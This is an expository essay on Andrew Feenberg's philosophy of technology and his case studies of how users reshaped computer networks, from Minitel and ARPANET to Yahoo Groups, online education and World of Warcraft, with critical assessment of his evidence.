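# Andrew Feenberg on the internet, virtual community and the struggle over its design

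## How users changed early computer networks, 1982 to 1999

Andrew Feenberg is a philosopher of technology who has taught at Simon Fraser University and worked on online teaching since the early 1980s. He studied under Herbert Marcuse of the Frankfurt School, a circle of German social theorists who asked how mass media and consumer goods reconcile people to the societies that control them. Feenberg's main claim about computer networks is that what they become depends on a contest among the states and companies that build them and the people who use them, and that the users sometimes win.

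### Why engineering alone does not settle a design

Feenberg starts from social constructivism, an approach in sociology that studies how inventions get their final shape. Its stock example is the bicycle, which Feenberg also uses in his introduction to *(Re)Inventing the Internet* (2012), a volume he edited with Norm Friesen. Early bicycles came in two main forms, a fast one with a big front wheel and a slower, steadier one with two wheels of the same size. Sportsmen wanted speed, people with errands wanted stability, and until that disagreement ended nobody could say what a good bicycle was. Constructivists call this condition interpretive flexibility. It ends in what they call closure, when one design wins, the alternatives become marginal, and all later improvement goes to the winner. The high-wheeler now looks like a clumsy first attempt partly because people stopped improving it.

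The standards that engineers follow then come to reflect the winners' purposes. Feenberg calls the result a technical code in *From Information to Communication*, his 1992 study of the French Minitel network. For the bicycle of the 1890s, the code required a seat well behind a small front wheel. An engineer can follow that rule without thinking about who will ride, yet it settled the design in favour of women, older riders and trips to the grocer's. A ramp cut into a pavement similarly serves people in wheelchairs.

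Feenberg argues that a technology's design is already political before anyone uses it, contrary to the common view that technology is a neutral tool. A design can be efficient and still favour one group, because engineers measure efficiency against goals and costs that somebody has chosen. *Critical Constructivism* gives the example of a factory whose managers may ignore the harm its waste does to the neighbours. The managers will pick an efficient process, but the neighbours, if asked, would probably have picked a different one that also worked.

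Users and other lay people can sometimes force a technically workable change, which Feenberg calls a democratic rationalization. In *Online Since the '80s*, a Center for American Progress interview, he contrasts this with the usual kind of rationalization, in which managers reorganise work from above by measurement and adjustment, as Henry Ford did with the assembly line. He insists on the word "rational" because the altered system still has to work, and experts have to be able to build it. Protests against pollution, for example, give chemists a new problem to solve, but the solution must still obey the laws of chemistry.

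The change can come about in three ways:

- Public controversy forces a redesign, as when lawsuits and regulation oblige a firm to clean up its waste.
- Experts and lay people work on a design together, which is participatory design. Feenberg's model for this kind of exchange, in Feenberg and Jandrić (2015), in *The Bursting Boiler of Digital Education*, is the AIDS patients who insisted on a say in how researchers set up drug trials.
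- Users invent a new function for something that already exists, which is creative appropriation. Most of the early network history belongs here.

These lay people are united by what Feenberg calls participant interests, which are interests people share because they depend on the same technical system. Patients with the same disease have them, and so do players of the same game. Elections represent people by where they live, so these interests have no obvious representative. Before computer networks, the people who held them often had no way to find one another.

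*What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?* objects that Feenberg's framework gives no way to judge whether a lay challenge advances democratic ideals. Feenberg concedes in *Critical Constructivism* that publics get things wrong, citing the anti-vaccination movement. He requires a challenge to uncover a real problem that experts could solve. This rules out the anti-vaccination movement, but it is little help when two groups both have real, solvable problems and want opposite designs.

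### Minitel

In 1974 only 12 per cent of French homes had a telephone, according to the OECD study *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998). The state set out to add 14 million lines in seven years. In 1978 two senior civil servants, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, urged the president to go further and join telephones to computers in a national information service. There was also a commercial motive. Manufacturers would run out of telephone orders once every home had one, and orders for terminals could replace them.

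The service, Teletel, let a subscriber dial into a host computer and read pages stored there. The terminal, called the Minitel, had a small screen, a keyboard, a built-in modem and hardly any memory. The telephone company gave it away, officially to replace the printed directory, but in fact to create a public large enough to attract other services. Users of Britain's earlier Prestel system had to buy a decoder for their television sets, and after five years it had 76,000 subscribers. Feenberg writes in his 2012 introduction that France handed out six million free terminals in the early 1980s, but the OECD's table shows that the total reached six million only in 1991. It lists 120,000 terminals in October 1983 and 1.9 million in 1985.

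Newspapers fought the plan, fearing for their advertising and their independence. The socialist government that took office in 1981 compromised: the telephone company could publish only the directory, and anyone with a publisher's licence could connect a host. The licence requirement ended in 1986. But the state agency kept the right to approve or refuse private services on its billing system, the Kiosque, as Hart notes in *The Teletel/Minitel System in France* (1988). The Kiosque charged callers by the minute on their telephone bills and passed part of the money to whoever ran the service.

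Subscribers looked up telephone numbers but made little other use of the stored information. The heaviest users wanted to communicate with each other. In the first trial, at Vélizy, the planners had included a channel for sending comments to the project team, and residents turned it into a general discussion. In 1982 hackers converted the technical support facility of Grétel, an information service, into a way for callers to exchange messages. The operators put up what Feenberg calls a "feeble (perhaps feigned) resistance", then adopted the invention and made a fortune from it.

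Other firms followed with programs that asked each caller for a pseudonym and a short self-description, then showed who else was online. Much of the talk was about sex, and the French called it "pink" messaging. In the summer of 1985 so many people were switching between services that the national data network crashed, which took banks and government agencies offline. A year later students coordinated a national strike through the messaging service of the newspaper *Libération*.

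None of this required changing the terminal. The planners had pictured a star network, in which each user connected to a central host and never to another user, but messaging software let the host relay messages between users. This is a fairly pure example of creative appropriation. The change served business as well as users. Operators billed by the minute, and a caller who chatted for an hour paid far more than one who checked a train time, so the operators had a strong reason to side with the hackers.

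In the 2012 introduction, Feenberg calls messaging the Minitel's "single most important usage". His 1992 study makes the more careful claim that messaging took up 40 per cent of domestic hours by 1987 but involved only a minority of users. Using the telephone company's data, the OECD puts chat services, which it calls "personals", at close to half of consumer traffic in 1987. Its breakdown for later years also includes business traffic.

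| Share of all Minitel use | 1988 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Business-to-business services | 27% | 22.8% |
| Personals | 19% | 15.2% |
| Electronic directory | 18% | 20.7% |
| Banking | 11% | 10.6% |

So the claim is true of the time consumers spent online in the mid-1980s. It is not true of the number of people using the services, because 85 per cent of Minitel users had consulted the directory in the month before a 1988 survey, and by 1992 it was not true of total time either. Feenberg's view has better support in the same OECD study, which attributes the network's growth from 1983 to 1987 primarily to the personals. Messaging brought in the traffic and the money, and by Feenberg's account it also helped pay for experiments in education, health and news.

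Users had changed what the Minitel was for, but they had not gained control of its prices or standards. After a public scandal in 1987, the telecommunications minister, Gérard Longuet, complained that a few chat services were enriching themselves on a network built with public money. The government and the telephone company introduced a code of conduct and a committee for disputes over access numbers, set different rates for different classes of service, and began to court business customers. Total hours of use, excluding the directory, peaked in 1993. The OECD attributes much of the later decline to proprietary standards, which made the system slow to adopt new technology while the internet, with its open standards, moved ahead. It also found that richer and better educated people were far more likely to have a terminal and use it, even when it was free.

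### E-mail on the ARPANET

Feenberg sees the same pattern in the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which went online in 1969 and was funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) of the US Defense Department. Its sponsors hoped that university scientists would share computers and data. While the network still linked only a few universities, an engineer added a program for sending mail. Feenberg reports in the 2012 introduction that the managers disliked the idea of wasteful socializing but let the mail continue when they came to see that it could build a community. In *Online Community and Democracy*, Feenberg (2017) gives a more dramatic version, in which the project's leaders meet at the Pentagon to decide whether human communication is a legitimate use of the network. He gives no source for the meeting.

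In either version, the managers could have said no. In the earlier text, Feenberg asks the reader to imagine universities and firms whose networks carried only official business, with no jokes, gossip or complaints. Such networks were technically possible, and they would have strengthened official communication but not the informal talk from which political opinion grows.

The episode is weaker evidence than the Minitel of what lay people can do, because an engineer wrote the program, researchers were its first users, and the people in charge gave permission. But it does show that a network's purpose can change after its builders have switched it on.

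Feenberg has given two accounts of the internet's original purpose. In the 2012 text, he stresses survival in war. A telephone network depends on a central exchange that one bomb could destroy, whereas packet switching, the technique behind the ARPANET, can route messages through many different computers. He adds that this military design now protects ordinary users, because a network without a centre is hard to control. In *The Internet as network, world, co-construction, and mode of governance* (2019), he says instead that the internet's creators meant it to support time-sharing, in which several people use one large computer at once.

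The historical record favours the later account of why ARPA paid for the network. In *Inventing the Internet* (1999), which Feenberg cites for the military story, the historian Janet Abbate explains that early packet-switching research at the RAND Corporation was aimed at surviving an attack, while ARPA wanted its researchers to share expensive machines. Plurality's *The Lost Dao* likewise describes how J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, funded time-sharing projects around the United States. The correction weakens the suggestion that ordinary users owe their freedom online to military planners, but it does not affect the e-mail story, since personal mail was not the plan on either account.

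### Patients on Prodigy

Feenberg did his own fieldwork in the 1990s while working with a medical centre for neurological diseases. In October 1995 he gave a paper in Dublin on people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nervous system, and he published it the following year. In *The Online Patient Meeting*, Feenberg (1995) examined transcripts from two groups. One was the *ALS Digest*, an edited internet journal with more than 800 subscribers. The other was an unmoderated discussion on Prodigy, a commercial online service, where dozens of patients and caregivers wrote and about 500 people read.

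The Prodigy group traded news of clinical trials, treatments for symptoms, and devices. They also encouraged one another and talked about their feelings, and they wrote at length about sex, including how desire persisted and how the illness interfered with it. Feenberg suspects that writing to people they knew only through a computer made this easier. His paper also reviews a 1990 trial in Cleveland that gave terminals to 26 people with AIDS. Like Minitel users, they favored communication, using those functions about ten times as much as the stored information and the decision exercises.

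The Prodigy members then drew up a list of priorities and presented it at a meeting with ALSA, the voluntary health agency that lobbied on their behalf. Support groups seldom did this. The members asked for trials of drugs in combination, and for researchers to replace placebos with historical controls, comparing treated patients with the records of earlier ones so that nobody in the trial would go without the drug. These demands are what Feenberg means by participant interests. Sociologists had described a "sick role" in which patients withdraw from ordinary duties and concentrate on getting well, each dealing with the doctors alone. The Prodigy patients were instead acting as a group with views on research design.

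The medical journal's editors objected that the article lacked "findings" and published it only under some pressure. In 2017 Feenberg recalled their objection as a failure to see what was coming, and said the study had shaped his confidence in the internet as an essentially democratic medium. He was right that online patient groups would grow, but the editors had a point, because the paper does not report how many of the 500 readers agreed with the list, or whether ALSA or any researcher acted on it. Without a changed trial, the list is only a demand for democratic rationalization.

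Feenberg's clearest example of patients who changed medical research is the AIDS patients, whose influence did not depend on computer networks. The 1995 paper attributes their power to the gay rights movement, which had organised many of them before they fell ill. The demand for historical controls also shows how patients' interests can conflict. Trials with historical controls compare people taking a drug with earlier patients instead of a placebo group. The earlier patients may differ in ways unrelated to the drug, so an ineffective treatment can more easily win approval. People who are dying now may reasonably accept that risk, but people who will fall ill in ten years also have an interest in these trials, and they had no part in the discussions on Prodigy.

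## The 2002 argument with Maria Bakardjieva about virtual community

By the end of the 1990s, companies were spending heavily to sell to the millions of people who had just come online. Feenberg and Maria Bakardjieva, a communication scholar who studied home internet use, asked whether users could still change the internet, as French users had changed the Minitel. Their paper, *Community Technology and Democratic Rationalization*, appeared in the journal *The Information Society* in 2002.

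### A shop or a meeting place

Bakardjieva and Feenberg begin with two models of the internet that were developing side by side. In the consumption model, businesses sell goods and deliver entertainment to individuals, who choose from what is offered and need not interact with one another. In the community model, people form lasting groups whose members write as well as read. They thought neither model had won, so users' demands could still influence how the internet developed.

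The two models need different software. A shop needs a catalogue, secure payment and a record of what each customer bought, while a group needs to know who its members are and what they said earlier. If investors fund only the shop's tools, groups have to use software that serves them badly, and if the groups then fail, it can look as if nobody wanted them.

In his 2017 article, Feenberg explains why small groups in particular had so much to gain. The telephone joined two people and broadcasting reached a mass audience, but committees, classes and support groups still had to meet in a room. He overstates this a little, since conference calls and amateur radio already existed. But unlike those, a written discussion doesn't require everyone to be free at the same moment.

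The models overlap, since a company may want groups to flourish and still design them for its own ends. Minitel chat, for example, was both a meeting place and a very profitable business. Bakardjieva and Feenberg recognised this overlap in a second joint article, which Leach summarises in *Virtual community* (2004). One type of online community they list is the business prospect, such as an online game or a forum meant to make employees more productive.

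### Whether online groups are communities

If strangers typing to each other online cannot form a community, little is lost when commerce comes to dominate the internet. Feenberg and Bakardjieva therefore had to address the long-running dispute over whether they can.

In *The Network Nation* (1978), the early enthusiasts Starr Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff predicted that people would use computer networks widely for work and education, that this would promote equality between the sexes, and that electronic discussion and voting would revive public debate. Their case rests on the difficulty of meeting in person. Over a network, people who share a concern but live far apart, or who cannot easily leave home, could talk every day.

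The critics thought that such talk lacked something a community needs. The media critic Neil Postman thought it lacked obligation, because members of an online group share an interest but owe each other nothing. Mark Slouka, a novelist and essayist, went further and saw in the new technologies "an attack on reality as human beings have always known it". The philosopher Albert Borgmann had complained in 1992 that people plugged into networks became shallow and distracted, but he later made a more careful argument. Söderlind (2005), in a review of *Community in the Digital Age*, explains that Borgmann came to distinguish three kinds of community. He accepted that the internet can support instrumental community, in which people use a group to get something done, and commodified community, in which they enjoy company on demand. But he thought that final community, which people value for its own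 sake, requires them to be bodily present.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most demanding version of the case in *On the Internet* (2001). He took it from Søren Kierkegaard, who hated the newspapers of the 1840s because they let readers hold opinions on everything without acting on any of them. Dreyfus thought people become serious by committing themselves to something they could lose, but online anyone can leave at any time. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes Dreyfus's remark that the Net captures "everything but the risk". He also quotes a reply from Ulises Mejias, who grants that software cuts some ties to the offline world but says it can also bring people closer.

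Postmodern theorists agreed with the critics that online life loosens people's ties to their bodies and to a single identity, but they welcomed this. Sherry Turkle's *Life on the Screen* (1995) describes players in text-based game worlds who learned about themselves by trying out several characters. Allucquère Rosanne Stone, in a book published the same year, describes a male psychiatrist who for years passed as a disabled woman on a commercial chat service, where other women confided in him. On this view, the old kind of self does not survive online, so asking whether the old kind of community does is a mistake. Turkle later grew worried. The Society Pages quotes her 2011 book on the appeal of "relationships the way we want them", which she feared would make people less able to cope with real ones.

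Bakardjieva and Feenberg reply that each party mistook features of the software of its time for features of the medium itself. Turoff had designed a conferencing system for groups whose members were known, and such groups tend to hold together. Critics in the 1990s were looking at the Web and open newsgroups, where strangers came and went. Turkle was looking at games in which everyone was expected to play a role.

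The best-known research of the period partly supports them. The HomeNet study at Carnegie Mellon University, which Bakardjieva reviews in *The Internet in Everyday Life*, began by giving free computers and internet access to 157 people in 48 Pittsburgh families. In 1998 the researchers reported that heavier users talked less with their families, had smaller social circles and felt lonelier, a result Dreyfus cited in his book. But the result did not hold when the team followed up some of the same families and added a new sample. Outgoing people with plenty of support now benefited from using the internet, while isolated people were somewhat worse off. The researchers concluded that the effects probably varied with the kind of user, the stage of use, the way people used the technology and its changing features. Software was therefore only one of several possible reasons why the early finding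 did not generalise.

The reply works less well against Borgmann and Dreyfus. Better software can show members who belongs to a group, but it cannot put them in the same room or give them something to lose by leaving. The ALS patients on Prodigy had something at stake, but the risk came from their illness, not from their ties to the group.

The sociologist Craig Calhoun raises an objection that does not depend on bodies. *Community without propinquity revisited* suggests that electronic ties foster "categorical identities" more than they foster dense networks of relationships. People with a categorical identity share one attribute, such as a diagnosis or a hobby, while people in a dense network deal with each other in several roles, such as neighbour, colleague and cousin. Calhoun wants more attention to publics that bring together people who differ in basic ways.

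Feenberg and Bakardjieva can concede much of this because by "community" they mean only a fairly stable, long-lasting group. Their 2004 article borrows from Benedict Anderson, a historian of nationalism, who held that all communities larger than a village are imagined and differ only in how people imagine them. A democratic rationalization needs a group that can recognise a shared problem and press for a solution, and such a group need not meet Borgmann's standard. Calhoun's point is harder to set aside, because a group whose members are alike in the one respect that matters may never hear from the people its demands would affect, such as the future patients who had no voice on Prodigy.

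The same article cites a 2001 Pew Internet & American Life Project survey in which 84 per cent of American internet users had contacted an online group at least once, and 79 per cent of those stayed in regular contact with one. Those figures show that online groups were common, but reveal little about the depth of the ties. Bakardjieva and Feenberg accept that many forums are "driven by fleeting interests, not unconditional commitments", according to Leach, and that the internet had not yet brought the large democratic gains optimists expected. They add that the pessimists' fears of isolation were greatly exaggerated.

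### What software a community needs

If design matters this much, it should be possible to say what a group needs from its software. The 2002 paper names four minimum conditions:

- **Bounding:** the group can close itself to outsiders.
- **Tracking:** members can see how far they have read in a discussion and carry on from there.
- **Archiving:** the group keeps a record that members can consult.
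- **Warranting:** members have stable and mostly genuine identities, so that others know whom they are dealing with.

The last condition would have helped the women who confided in Stone's psychiatrist. Stone herself had written about a "warrant" that ties an online persona to a physical body.

Three tools available to ordinary users around 2000 show how the conditions work in practice. Newsgroups were public discussion boards spread across many servers, mailing lists sent each message to every subscriber, and Yahoo! Clubs let anyone set up a free group on Yahoo's website.

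| | Bounding | Tracking | Archiving | Warranting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | No; anyone could read them | Yes; the reader's program marked old messages | Not built in; servers dropped old messages, though outside services kept copies | No; people could post under any name |
| Mailing lists | Yes, if the owner approved subscribers | Weak; left to each member's e-mail program | Optional | Partial; a working e-mail address |
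| Yahoo! Clubs | Yes, if the founder chose | Weak; the browser might show which links a member had opened | Yes, on Yahoo's computers | Partial; a Yahoo account, which needed no proof of identity |

None of the three met all four conditions. Yahoo! Clubs did well on bounding and archiving, and a founder could use both without technical skill.

However, "minimum" is too strong a word for these four conditions. In the early 1990s, the communication researcher Nancy Baym studied a newsgroup for fans of American soap operas and found friendships, running jokes and habits of politeness, even though the group had neither bounding nor warranting. Its members made up for the missing features by custom, so it is more accurate to say that the conditions make a community easier to sustain.

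Bounding an online group gives its members the privacy to speak freely, but it can also keep outsiders from hearing them. Shani Orgad's research on online breast cancer groups, which Bakardjieva reviews, found that women used them to describe their illness in their own terms instead of the doctors'. But what they said stayed within the group and did not change how the wider culture understood the disease.

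Elizabeth Mynatt and colleagues had proposed a different list in 1998, after studying online places at a research laboratory and a school. They named five affordances, or features of a setting that make certain actions possible: persistence, periodicity, boundaries, engagement and authoring. Boundaries match bounding, and persistence overlaps with archiving. Periodicity adds a regular rhythm, such as a weekly meeting. Engagement means that people can take part in different ways, and authoring lets them change the place itself.

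Authoring matters most for Feenberg's argument because users who can redesign their online meeting place don't have to wait for its owner to do it. The founder of a Yahoo! Club could choose its topic and members but could not change how the software worked.

### Where the outcome would be decided

Bakardjieva and Feenberg thought the future of online community was being decided in three places. The first was the workplace, where employers were buying groupware, software that lets teams share documents and hold discussions. Businesses had their own reasons for needing closed groups, records and known identities, and they could pay for these features. An employer that pays for the system can usually also read what employees write on it.

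The second was local community networks, which connected the residents of a town or neighbourhood. Bakardjieva describes research on two such places. In Netville, a wired suburb near Toronto, people on the residents' mailing list knew more of their neighbours, and they organised a protest against the developer so quickly that he was surprised. They got better service than usual, and the developer gave way on many of the decisions they opposed. In Blacksburg, Virginia, the network made it easier for people to act if they already wanted to. Residents who went online for civic purposes became more involved in their community, but heavy users with other interests did not.

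The third place was the commercial portal, a website such as Yahoo that combined search, news, shopping and groups. Feenberg and Bakardjieva warned that Yahoo reserved the power to delete groups, even those their members had run for years, and to reuse what members had posted.

Yahoo folded its Clubs into a larger service, Yahoo Groups, in 2002, and the archives lasted until 2019. On 16 October that year Verizon, the telecommunications company that by then owned Yahoo, announced that it would delete all the groups' messages and files on 14 December, according to the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. The service had hosted hobbyists, fans and support groups for 18 years. ARRL's *Yahoo Groups Shutdown has Ham Radio Interest Groups Seeking to Save Content* (2019) describes amateur radio operators hurrying to retrieve their groups' content.

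Users protested, and two weeks before the deadline, volunteers from the non-profit organisation behind Archive of Our Own asked Verizon in an open letter for at least six more months, according to Fanlore's *Yahoo! Groups Content Purge*. Yahoo took the archives offline in December but gave members about seven more weeks, until the end of January 2020, to request their data. The company's export tool left out many attachments, photos, polls and databases, according to *Yahoo! Groups* by Archive Team, a volunteer group that copies websites before they close. Vice's *Verizon Is Blocking Efforts to Preserve Internet History* covers the dispute between the company and the archivists. The groups continued only as mailing lists until Yahoo closed those too in December 2020.

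ZKM, a German centre for art and media, estimates in *Yahoo Groups Content Purge* that Archive Team saved about 1.8 billion public messages from roughly 1.5 million groups, out of more than 10 million. A separate project saved around 300,000 fan groups. ZKM counts all private groups as permanently lost. That is slightly overstated, because some members had downloaded copies, but no public archive of those groups exists.

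The warning about deletion came true and exposed a gap in the four conditions. Yahoo's groups had bounding and archiving, but the company owned the archive. Rhizome's *Representative Samples Yahoo Groups* (2019) points out that volunteers had trouble saving the material because it was spread over many communities and often lay behind a login. The bounding that had protected the groups from outsiders also hindered these volunteers. A fifth condition, that members can take their records and leave, would have helped these groups more than any improvement in tracking.

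### Bakardjieva's home users

Feenberg and Bakardjieva returned to their argument in "Consumers or Citizens?", the opening chapter of *Community in the Digital Age* (2004), which Feenberg edited with Darin Barney. Feenberg's *Selected Articles* list the chapter under the 2002 paper, as another version of it. By Bakardjieva's summary, its claim is that online groups let people work out together what their situation means, and act on matters that are not strictly political but affect how well they live. The book also includes dissenting views from Borgmann and Dreyfus. In the preface, Feenberg and Barney (2004) say that they tried to avoid arguing for a single point of view.

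Another chapter, by Bakardjieva alone, draws on her interviews with ordinary people in Canada who were among the first to use the internet at home and did not use it professionally. She wanted to know how they had come to use it and what it meant in the rest of their lives. Söderlind found the chapter a welcome contrast to the philosophers, who she thought tended to picture an academic alone at a computer with too much to read.

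Most newcomers had learned with help from what Bakardjieva calls a "warm expert", a friend or relative who understood computers and knew the newcomer well enough to show what the internet could do for him or her in particular. The uses people then found depended on their circumstances. She calls these patterns "use genres" because people in similar situations arrived at similar uses.

She also rejects the choice between real and virtual community. People in her study took part in online groups to very different degrees, and she places these forms of contact on the same scale as the rest of their social lives. This view answers the critics better than the argument about software does. Dreyfus compares an online group with a life of full commitment, but someone at home in the evening may be choosing between the group and no company at all.

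Interviews of this kind can show that a use exists and why it matters to someone, but not how common it is. Bakardjieva acknowledges that critics accuse such research of looking through "pink glasses", and replies that she deliberately looks for unusual practices that others could take up. The larger studies she reviews had mixed results. The HomeNet families had not expected computers to be very useful for talking to people, yet chat soon became their main use of the internet, much as it had for the Minitel's heaviest users. But when Sonia Livingstone and Magdalena Bober studied British children in 2003, they found that the children took to online shopping and entertainment much more readily than to anything creative or civic.

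## The 2012 book (Re)Inventing the Internet: three models and five case studies

Ten years after the paper with Bakardjieva, far more people were online, and a few companies owned many of the places where they met. Feenberg still thought the outcome of the struggle over the internet's design was open. In March 2012 he and Friesen published *(Re)Inventing the Internet*, a short book. Feenberg's introduction sets out the theory, and five chapters apply it to cases.

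### Three models of an unfinished network

In his introduction, Feenberg argues that the internet had not reached closure, the point at which people stop arguing about what a technology is for, as they have with the refrigerator. His evidence is that people were still arguing fiercely about whether the internet frees its users or merely sells to them. He thought three versions of it were still competing.

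In the information model, people use the network to look things up. Feenberg thinks this model is unlikely to prevail, because users of both the Minitel and the early internet preferred talking to each other. He probably dismissed it too quickly. A 2011 Pew survey found that 92 per cent of American internet users used search engines, the same share as used e-mail.

The consumption model arrived late. In the internet's early years, anyone who tried to sell things on it could receive hundreds or even thousands of hostile e-mails. That changed in the early 1990s, when the American authorities allowed commercial activity and many companies moved online. Feenberg expected the biggest growth to come when film and television did the same. He warned that entertainment companies and internet providers wanted the legal right to deliver their programmes faster than other traffic. This would end network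 neutrality, the rule that a network treats all messages alike. He cited radio as a precedent, since it began with education and public programming but business soon turned it into entertainment.

Only the community model has democratic potential, in Feenberg's view, and he says what it needs:

- Every participant can publish as well as read, which he calls reciprocity.
- The network stays neutral, so that amateur, unprofitable or politically awkward messages travel as well as films do.
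- People can start new kinds of association without asking a company or a bureaucracy. Much of this work falls to unpaid volunteers, including open-source programmers, who publish their code for others to use and change.
- Nobody builds strict copyright enforcement into the technology itself.

The 2002 list described what a single group needs from its software, while these conditions concern the network that all groups share. The new list omits ownership, although Feenberg and Bakardjieva had warned about Yahoo's power to delete groups. A company that runs a popular site could respect all of these conditions on the wider network and still do as it liked with the site.

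### Changing the software

Edward Hamilton and Feenberg ask whether computers push universities towards automated teaching. In the late 1990s, enthusiasts and critics both assumed they did. The management writer Peter Drucker predicted that traditional universities would become "wastelands", and the historian David Noble feared that packaged courses would replace professors. Hamilton and Feenberg reply with the history of two systems that used computers in opposite ways.

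PLATO, the earlier system, kept its lessons on a central computer. Each unit had objectives, a body of information, exercises and a test, and the program controlled the student's progress. Specialists wrote the units, so instructors had little to do except choose and administer them. By the mid-1970s one installation could handle about a thousand students at once. Hamilton and Feenberg trace this design to the distance education of the time, whose theorists had already divided teaching into separate functions that a machine could then perform for a student working alone.

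The other system came out of a management course that the Western Behavioral Sciences Institute opened in La Jolla, California, in January 1982. Feenberg worked on it himself. Participants met in person for a week twice a year, and in between, university teachers led month-long seminars over Turoff's conferencing system. Nobody knew how to run a class this way. Opening with "Greetings! Here we go" and some very general questions drew few replies. Sending out what amounted to a lecture, followed by hard problems, did no better. The seminars worked when the teacher set the scene, answered promptly and regularly drew the students' contributions together. The system's "quick reference card" was 16 pages long, so the staff also wrote a simpler set of commands to run on top of the software.

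The course grew from eight participants to more than 150, in over two dozen countries. Its growth is good evidence that computers allowed another kind of teaching, but weaker evidence that universities could have adopted it widely. The students attended an executive programme with no grades or certificates, and the chapter has no measure of what they learned. Hamilton and Feenberg also admit that a class led by a live teacher has to stay small, so it saves a university very little money.

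By 2012 most North American campuses used commercial course software that favoured delivering material over holding discussions. Moodle, an open-source rival that teachers could modify, reportedly had more than 43 million users. Some faculty had also won through ordinary politics. Professors and students in the California State University system helped block a corporate-sponsored plan to wire the campuses, and the faculty senate at San Diego State adopted a policy protecting teachers' control of online courses.

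Players of an online game are bound by a licence agreement and have no equivalent of the senates that professors have. The agreement for *World of Warcraft*, which had more than 12 million subscribers by late 2010, gave its operator Blizzard ownership of anything players said or did in the game. Sara Grimes and Feenberg ask how play on this scale becomes a form of social order, like markets and bureaucracies. They call the process ludification. As a company turns play into code, the game becomes more closed off from the rest of life, its limits and rules become more rigid, and the program measures everything the player does. If the program makes a cliff impossible to climb, players can't agree to bend that rule as children in a playground could. Players keep some playfulness, which for Grimes and Feenberg means testing the system, mocking it and getting round it.

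Players sold game items for real money, wrote add-ons, and crashed servers in protest by gathering in one place. When a contagious spell spread beyond the battle it was designed for, some players infected others on purpose. The chapter dates this outbreak to 2007, but it happened in 2005; two epidemiologists wrote about it in 2007. Grimes and Feenberg take these examples from other people's research and use them to illustrate their theory, so the chapter does not test it.

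Some of that research complicates their argument. The sociologist T. L. Taylor found that certain add-ons let players measure each other's performance, which pressured everyone to play in the approved way. Players who gain some control over a system may use that control to make the system stricter. Feenberg writes in the introduction that game companies usually give in to unauthorised changes and try to co-opt them. But the chapter describes no case in which players made Blizzard change its rules, and Blizzard had designed the game to accept add-ons.

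Kate Milberry writes about "tech activists", people with programming skills in the global justice movement, which became widely known through the Seattle protests of 1999. They ran the movement's websites and mailing lists and adapted wikis, which are websites that readers can edit. Milberry argues that they built the movement's principles, such as cooperation and the absence of hierarchy, into these tools. She calls the result prefigurative because its users practise, on a small scale, the society they hope to create. She also argues that working this way online changed how activists organised offline. The influence may well have run the other way, since the people who chose and rewrote the software already disliked hierarchy.

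Feenberg thinks lay people normally have to win over the experts and then get their concerns into the training of the next generation. Milberry's activists could skip both steps because they were the experts. Most patients and players are not, so we can learn little from her case about their chances.

### Acting without changing the software

Most people will never rewrite a program, but they live with systems that watch them. Many scholars of surveillance follow Michel Foucault, who described how people under constant observation learn to police themselves. Friesen, Feenberg, Grace Smith and Shannon Lowe think this approach neglects what the watched person experiences, so they use phenomenology, a philosophical method that describes experience from the first-person point of view.

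Friesen and his colleagues start from Jean-Paul Sartre's story of someone peering through a keyhole, absorbed in the scene, who hears footsteps in the hall and suddenly feels what it is to be an object in another person's eyes. They add their own short description of a woman using a bank machine. She watches the others while she waits in the queue, and knows they are watching her when her turn comes. She tears up her receipt before she leaves, though the bank's computers keep their own record. They conclude that people need a gap between themselves and their data. If everyone knew your salary, medical history and family quarrels, you could no longer decide how to present yourself.

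They ask only that readers recognise the experience and do not claim that it is typical. That is a reasonable standard for an account of what being watched feels like. But the description cannot show that surveillance can be resisted, so they rely on political events such as the Egyptian uprising of 2011, which activists used Facebook to organise. They acknowledge the weakness of that position, since the activists did not own the network and a government could shut it off or set up false profiles to entrap them.

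Bakardjieva's chapter has the book's strongest field evidence on ordinary users. Between 2002 and 2004, interviewers visited 74 households in Calgary, Canada, and spoke with 192 people, first together as a household and then individually at the computer. Many did not know what "civic participation" meant. One person gave the example of checking a town's website for the time of the Canada Day fireworks.

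Yet their accounts of daily life often touched on politics. Bakardjieva uses the term subactivism for small decisions and actions that have a political or ethical side but stay within everyday life. A woman she calls Elizabeth had a mother with Alzheimer's disease in a care home. Elizabeth looked up staff ratios and qualifications at care homes, found organisations concerned with long-term care, and e-mailed the government about the lack of funding. The internet made it easier for her to turn a private worry into a complaint about public policy. Another woman, Miriam, who was disabled after a stroke, taught herself online how the city's government worked and ran for a seat on its council. She lost, which she blamed on a lack of money.

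Bakardjieva picked these stories because they were suggestive, and she did not count how many of the 192 people did anything similar. Most of those she quotes had higher education. She reports no effect from Elizabeth's e-mails. Gregory, a medical scientist, wrote to the prime minister about three times a year, mainly about Iraq, and had never had a meaningful reply. Bakardjieva calls the consequences of subactivism "neither revolutionary, nor even conspicuous". She thinks subactivism will continue to have little influence unless someone connects it to organised politics, and she leaves open how to do that.

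### Are such cases marginal?

Darin Barney, who had edited the 2004 volume with Feenberg, thought people were making too much of examples like these. In a 2011 interview that Feenberg quotes in the introduction, Barney called them "a tear in a salty sea of hegemonic encounters" with digital technology. He wanted researchers to keep documenting them but also to remember that the technology as a whole served the power of wealth.

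Other critics regard busy online groups as part of the problem. The media theorist Christian Fuchs argued in 2010 that people who post on commercial sites are working for the owners without pay, because their activity produces the audience and the data that the owners sell to advertisers. If so, livelier communities are worth more to the owners. The political theorist Jodi Dean is more concerned with the effect on politics. In what she calls communicative capitalism, so many messages circulate that sending one starts to feel like taking action, while the people in power need not answer. Gregory fits her description well, since he liked e-mailing the prime minister because it took him half an hour and then "I can forget about it".

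The journalist Malcolm Gladwell had made a similar complaint in 2010 when he asked how much courage it takes to sign an online petition. Feenberg thought this a silly comparison. He replied that the internet should be compared to the telephone trees and leaflets that civil rights activists used to organise, not to the sit-ins. That is a good answer for people who are organising something, but Gregory's letters were not part of any campaign.

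Feenberg (2014) answers Barney at more length in *Great Refusal or Long March*, a chapter for a book that Fuchs co-edited. He describes the visible political campaigns as the tip of an iceberg. Below them is a much broader growth in people's ability to act on the systems they depend on, including schools, hospitals and games. Marx found workers' shared interests in their relation to factory machinery, and Feenberg presents participant interests as an extension of that idea beyond the factory.

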